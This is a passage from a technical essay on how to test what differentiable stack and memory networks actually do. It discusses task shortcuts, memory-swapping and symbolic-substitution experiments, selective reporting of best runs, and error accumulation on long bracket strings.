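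Delétang and colleagues tested networks on a "missing duplicate" task, in which the input is a string written twice with one symbol hidden, and the network has to name the hidden symbol. The task appears to require comparing the two halves position by position, and they class it as context-sensitive. A network with a nondeterministic stack scored 100%, while the ordinary Stack-RNN scored 55.2%. When they reduced the nondeterministic stack to a single cell, the network still solved the task perfectly. They conjecture that it used the mixed contents of that cell as extra memory.

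The task also has a shortcut. A string written twice contains an even number of 1s, so the hidden symbol is a 1 exactly when the number of visible 1s is odd. Tracking parity takes one bit, which would explain why one cell was enough. From the score alone, a reader could easily have concluded that the network used a far more elaborate algorithm.

Other designers tried to build in reliance on the memory by making it hard for the controller to work without it. *Learning to Remember, Forget and Ignore using Attention Control in Memory* (2018) limits the controller to five hidden units, fewer than the number of values in one input vector, so that it can't serve as a second working memory. *The Kanerva Machine* (2018) removes the controller's direct output from a differentiable neural computer, which leaves the memory as the only source of the answer. *Robust and Scalable Differentiable Neural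 Computer for Question Answering* (2018) keeps the direct connection but randomly switches off parts of it during training. This encourages the network to use its memory but doesn't guarantee that the finished network will rely on it, because the whole connection is available again after training.

None of these measures shows what the memory contributes to a given answer.

### Swapping what the memory holds

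Few, if any, published experiments swap stack contents between two runs of a differentiable stack network. The closest experiments use systems with other kinds of memory, and their designs would also apply to stacks.

*Does Video Memory Use What It Retrieves?* (2026) replaces the content that a video model reads from memory at one step, while leaving the query, the memory locations, the weights and all earlier computation unchanged. It also explains that a single wrong memory is not enough of a control, because a memory from an unrelated video differs from the right one in the general scene as well as the exact place it shows. The method therefore uses a series of replacements that remove more and more information, including a wrong memory from the same video. Similarly, in the bracket example, a stack taken from a random string would probably have the wrong depth as well as the wrong bracket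 types, and the output could change for either reason. The pair `([[]]` and `[[[]]` avoids this problem because the strings differ only in their first bracket.

Comparing the effects of swapping and blanking a record can separate the value of the right content from the value of having any content. *Coding Agent Memory Post-training* (2026) did this with language-model agents that save notes in text files. It stopped each run at the same point and continued it with the original notes, blank notes or notes from another task. Blank notes reduced the success rate by 14.1 percentage points and another task's notes reduced it by 11.5, so most of the benefit came from having the right notes.

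A model can also rely on its memory even when the proposed explanation of that reliance is wrong. *Beyond Success Rate* (2026) tested models that control robots and found a modest benefit from reading memory when the camera image was blacked out. But substituting resampled memories changed the outcome only 0.5 percentage points more often than permuting them, a difference well within chance. The models were sensitive to changes in their memory, but the paper could not establish that they used the fact the task required.

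*STAPLE* (2026) studies language models with a fixed table of vectors, one for each token. Removing the table showed that the models needed it, but not how it affected individual answers. A follow-up experiment gave the model a word problem containing the number 60 and replaced the table entry for 60 with the one for 120. The model's intermediate steps and final answer changed to those for a problem that contained 120. In other examples, the surrounding text gradually overrode the substituted entry, so the table is one influence among several.

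### Replacing representations with a formula

McCoy, Soulos and colleagues (2026) took substitution much further in *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks*. They replaced a network's vectors with ones computed from a formula and checked whether the network still behaved the same way.

The formula treats an input as a set of fillers, each in a role. In "cats chase dogs", "cats" fills the role of subject and "dogs" that of object. Each filler has a vector f and each role a vector r, and the whole input gets the vector

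E = W(Σᵢ fᵢ ⊗ rᵢ) + b

The symbol ⊗ stands for the tensor product, which multiplies every number in one vector by every number in the other. Training adjusts f, r, W and b until E is as close as possible to the network's own vector. The experimenter has to guess the roles in advance.

The first test used ten recurrent networks that reverse lists of up to six letters. With each letter's role defined as its position counted from both ends, the networks still reversed at least 99.98% of the test lists when given the formula's vectors. The formula worked poorly when positions were counted only from the left or when every letter had the same role. These failures show that the method doesn't succeed with just any description.

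McCoy and colleagues then studied GPT-OSS-20b, an open-weight language model from OpenAI. They replaced its vectors for the input at every layer, except those for the text common to all the problems. Across six tasks in arithmetic, logic, code and grammar, the largest average drop in accuracy was 2.36 percentage points.

They also edited single parts. Subtracting the vector for one filler in its role and adding the vector for another filler in that role should have the same effect as changing the input. In a toy version, the letters A, B and C have codes 1, 2 and 3, so the pair CA has the vector (3, 1). Subtracting (0, 1) for "A in second place" and adding (0, 2) for "B in second place" gives (3, 2), the vector for CB. In GPT-OSS, replacing the vector for the 3 in −2 + 3 × −4 with the vector for an 8 in the same role should change the answer from −14 to −34, and edits of this type worked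 97.8% of the time. Other edits moved an adjective from the object of a sentence to its subject. The average success rate over 31 kinds of edit was 90.3%.

This is much stronger evidence than a resemblance between vectors and symbols, but it has limits, which McCoy and colleagues describe. Success means that the formula contains the information the network needs, but the formula may also contain information that the network doesn't encode. For example, a network that counts positions only from the left would also pass with roles that count from both ends. The formula also describes the vectors without showing how the network computes them.

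A separate decoder reconstructed sentences with 71% accuracy from GPT-OSS's vector for the final full stop, and with 96% accuracy from the formula's version of that vector. The formula's version therefore did better than the original, much as the extracted automata outperformed their networks. McCoy and colleagues take this as a sign that the network realises the symbolic structure only approximately.

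The method would suit a stack well. An experimenter could fit a formula that computes each cell's vector from that cell's bracket and the one below it. Halfway through a string, the experimenter could write the computed vectors into the memory and let the network process the rest.

### Which runs end up in a figure

Most published plots show one network on one string, usually a network that learned the task. Delétang and colleagues report the best score over their random starts because they want to know whether an architecture can learn the right algorithm at all. That is a sensible choice for their question. It says little about what a typical trained network does, as their own averages show:

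| Network and task | Best score | Mean | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stack-RNN, reversal | 100.0% | 96.2% | 12.1 |
| Stack-RNN, carrying out stack commands | 100.0% | 93.8% | 15.1 |
| Tape-RNN, duplicating a string | 100.0% | 90.0% | 16.3 |
| Tape-RNN, binary addition | 100.0% | 74.3% | 10.6 |
| Tape-RNN, missing duplicate | 100.0% | 66.1% | 23.3 |

Part of the Tape-RNN's lead could come from having more attempts. For each task, the Stack-RNN had 30 runs (ten random starts at three learning rates), while the Tape-RNN had 180 because it also had several settings for the number of tapes and the extra computing time. A design that learns a task in only 2% of runs would have a 45% chance of at least one success in 30 runs and a 97% chance in 180. However, the Tape-RNN's higher averages on several of these tasks suggest that it has a real advantage too.

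A plotted run from a successful network is still good evidence about that network. To support a claim about the architecture, researchers would need to record all ten networks on many strings and report how often the largest action weight matched the automaton's move. Records from the failed networks would also be useful, because if a failed network's stack actions look just as orderly, orderliness can't explain why the others succeeded.

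### Errors that build up on long strings

A record can match an automaton closely on a short string even though the small differences eventually ruin the output. Mali, Kifer and colleagues (2020), in *Recognizing Long Grammatical Sequences Using Recurrent Networks*, trained superposition stack networks with eight hidden units on Dyck-2 strings of up to 55 symbols. All the designs below reached 100% in their best run on test strings of up to 102 symbols. The group then tried the best networks on longer strings:

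| Controller | Up to 120 symbols | Up to 160 symbols |
|---|---|---|
| Plain recurrent | 86.5% | 53% |
| LSTM | 83.2% | 65% |
| Multiplicative LSTM | 89.5% | 85% |
| Multiplicative recurrent | 92% | 90% |

In a multiplicative controller, the current symbol changes how the previous hidden state affects the next one. The 53% is probably not chance level, because an LSTM without a stack scored close to zero on the same tests. That would be very odd if the tests measured only whether the network accepted or rejected each string.

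The rule "push opening brackets and pop closing ones" predicts 100% accuracy at every length. It fits these networks up to about 100 symbols, but then fails badly for two of the four. A complete explanation has to include the size of the errors. Suppose a superposition stack gives the intended action a weight of 0.995 at every step. A plot of the actions would look perfect throughout, but the weight of the whole intended sequence would fall to 0.76 after 55 steps, 0.60 after 102 and 0.45 after 160.

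Mali and colleagues proposed two remedies. They added small random numbers to the hidden state during training, and made the network copy its previous hidden state, instead of computing a new one, once it had processed more than one no-op. Noise plausibly helps because a network trained with it can succeed only if its states tend to recover from small disturbances. Copying removes a source of drift at steps where nothing should change. The group warns that even slight noise in the weights of the stack operations can alter the network's entire prediction.

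With noise, the mean score of the plain-controller design on Dyck-2 rose from 97.58% to 99.99%. It is hard to tell which change caused the improvement, because the paper makes separate comparisons for noise, noise with the copying rule, and the order of the training examples, and the figures for the weaker alternative are identical in all three. The copying rule is also a slightly odd fix for Dyck-2, where the textbook automaton pushes or pops at every symbol. If the rule did help, these networks were using no-ops that the automaton doesn't have.

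### A stack that provably does not drift

Stogin, Mali and Giles (2020), in *Provably Stable Interpretable Encodings of Context Free Grammars in RNNs*, describe a stack that corrects small errors at every step. It mixes the results of push, pop and no-op like a superposition stack, then passes every number x in every cell through the function

h(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−H(x − ½)))

where H sets how steep the function is. Numbers above ½ move towards 1, and numbers below ½ move towards 0. With H = 20, a cell value of 0.9 becomes 0.9997 and a value of 0.1 becomes 0.0003. In the earlier worked example, the string `(())` with action weights of 0.9 and 0.1 left 0.081 in the top cell of a stack that should have been empty. With this correction, the same weights leave about 0.00005.

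The theorem compares a network that uses this stack with an ideal pushdown automaton written as vectors. For any sufficiently small error ε, there is a steepness H that keeps every state value and every cell within ε of the ideal at every step, however long the string. The proof is by induction. If all the values are within ε of the ideal before a step, the weighted sums the network computes are off by at most a constant times ε, and a steep enough h maps those sums to new values that are again within ε of the ideal.

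The result requires the weights to encode the rules of a known deterministic automaton, exactly or nearly so, and the network to start in exactly the right state with the right stack. H must also be large enough for the chosen ε, and the stack needs room for the whole string. Stogin and colleagues therefore prove that a stable network exists and show how to build it, but they don't prove that gradient descent would find one. A steep h makes the actions sharper but training harder, because its slope almost vanishes away from the threshold. With H = 20, the slope is 5 at a value of ½ but only 0.007 at 0.9.

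The theorem doesn't cover the stacks that Joulin and Mikolov or Delétang's group trained, which average values without correcting them. For a trained network with the corrected stack, we could at least check the theorem's main requirement by recording how close any value comes to ½ before h acts on it.

### What success on longer strings can establish

Delétang and colleagues tested networks on strings of up to 500 symbols. They say that without extracting and analysing the automata the networks implement, they cannot strictly claim that the networks succeed on strings of any length.

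They also argue that success far beyond the training length is "strong evidence" for the correct algorithm, because the longer strings share the structure of an infinite language. Their networks trained on strings of at most 40 symbols, and the longest test strings were more than twelve times as long. The argument is strong against a lookup table of training strings, which has no entries for strings of 500 symbols, and against a copy of the whole input in the hidden state. It is hard to explain the Stack-RNN's perfect score on reversal without giving the stack some role.

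The argument is weaker against slow drift. Delétang and colleagues found that accuracy declines slightly with length even on some tasks they count as solved, which they attribute to accumulating numerical errors. Results at an intermediate length can be misleading. In Mali and colleagues' experiments, the best runs of all four designs were perfect at nearly twice the training length, but ranged from 53% to 90% at about three times that length.

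Longer test strings also aren't necessarily harder. A balanced bracket string of 40 symbols, drawn uniformly at random, reaches a maximum depth of about 6 on average, and one of 500 symbols reaches about 27. Test strings twelve times as long as the training strings may therefore be only about four times as deep, although a 500-symbol string can reach a depth of 250. If a network makes no errors on 1,000 random strings, its error rate on strings of that kind is below about 0.3%, with 95% confidence, but the result is almost no evidence of how it handles the deepest ones. In the missing-duplicate task, a shortcut such as parity would succeed at every length, even though it isn't the algorithm the experimenters intended.

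A network may drift away from the machine extracted from it, as Sun and colleagues' palindrome network did. A claim about inputs of any length therefore needs both an extracted machine and an argument, like the one for the corrected stack, that errors shrink again before the next step.

An observer can use the record of stack actions to predict where the network should fail. If each intended action has a weight of 0.999, the weight of the whole intended sequence drops to one half after about 690 steps, roughly the number needed to reverse a string of 350 symbols. With a weight of 0.9999, the string can be about 3,500 symbols long. These estimates are rough, because wrong actions can cancel out and the controller may tolerate some blur in what it reads. But if accuracy starts to fall near the predicted length, and this holds across trained networks with different predicted lengths, the record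 explains the networks' mistakes as well as their correct outputs.
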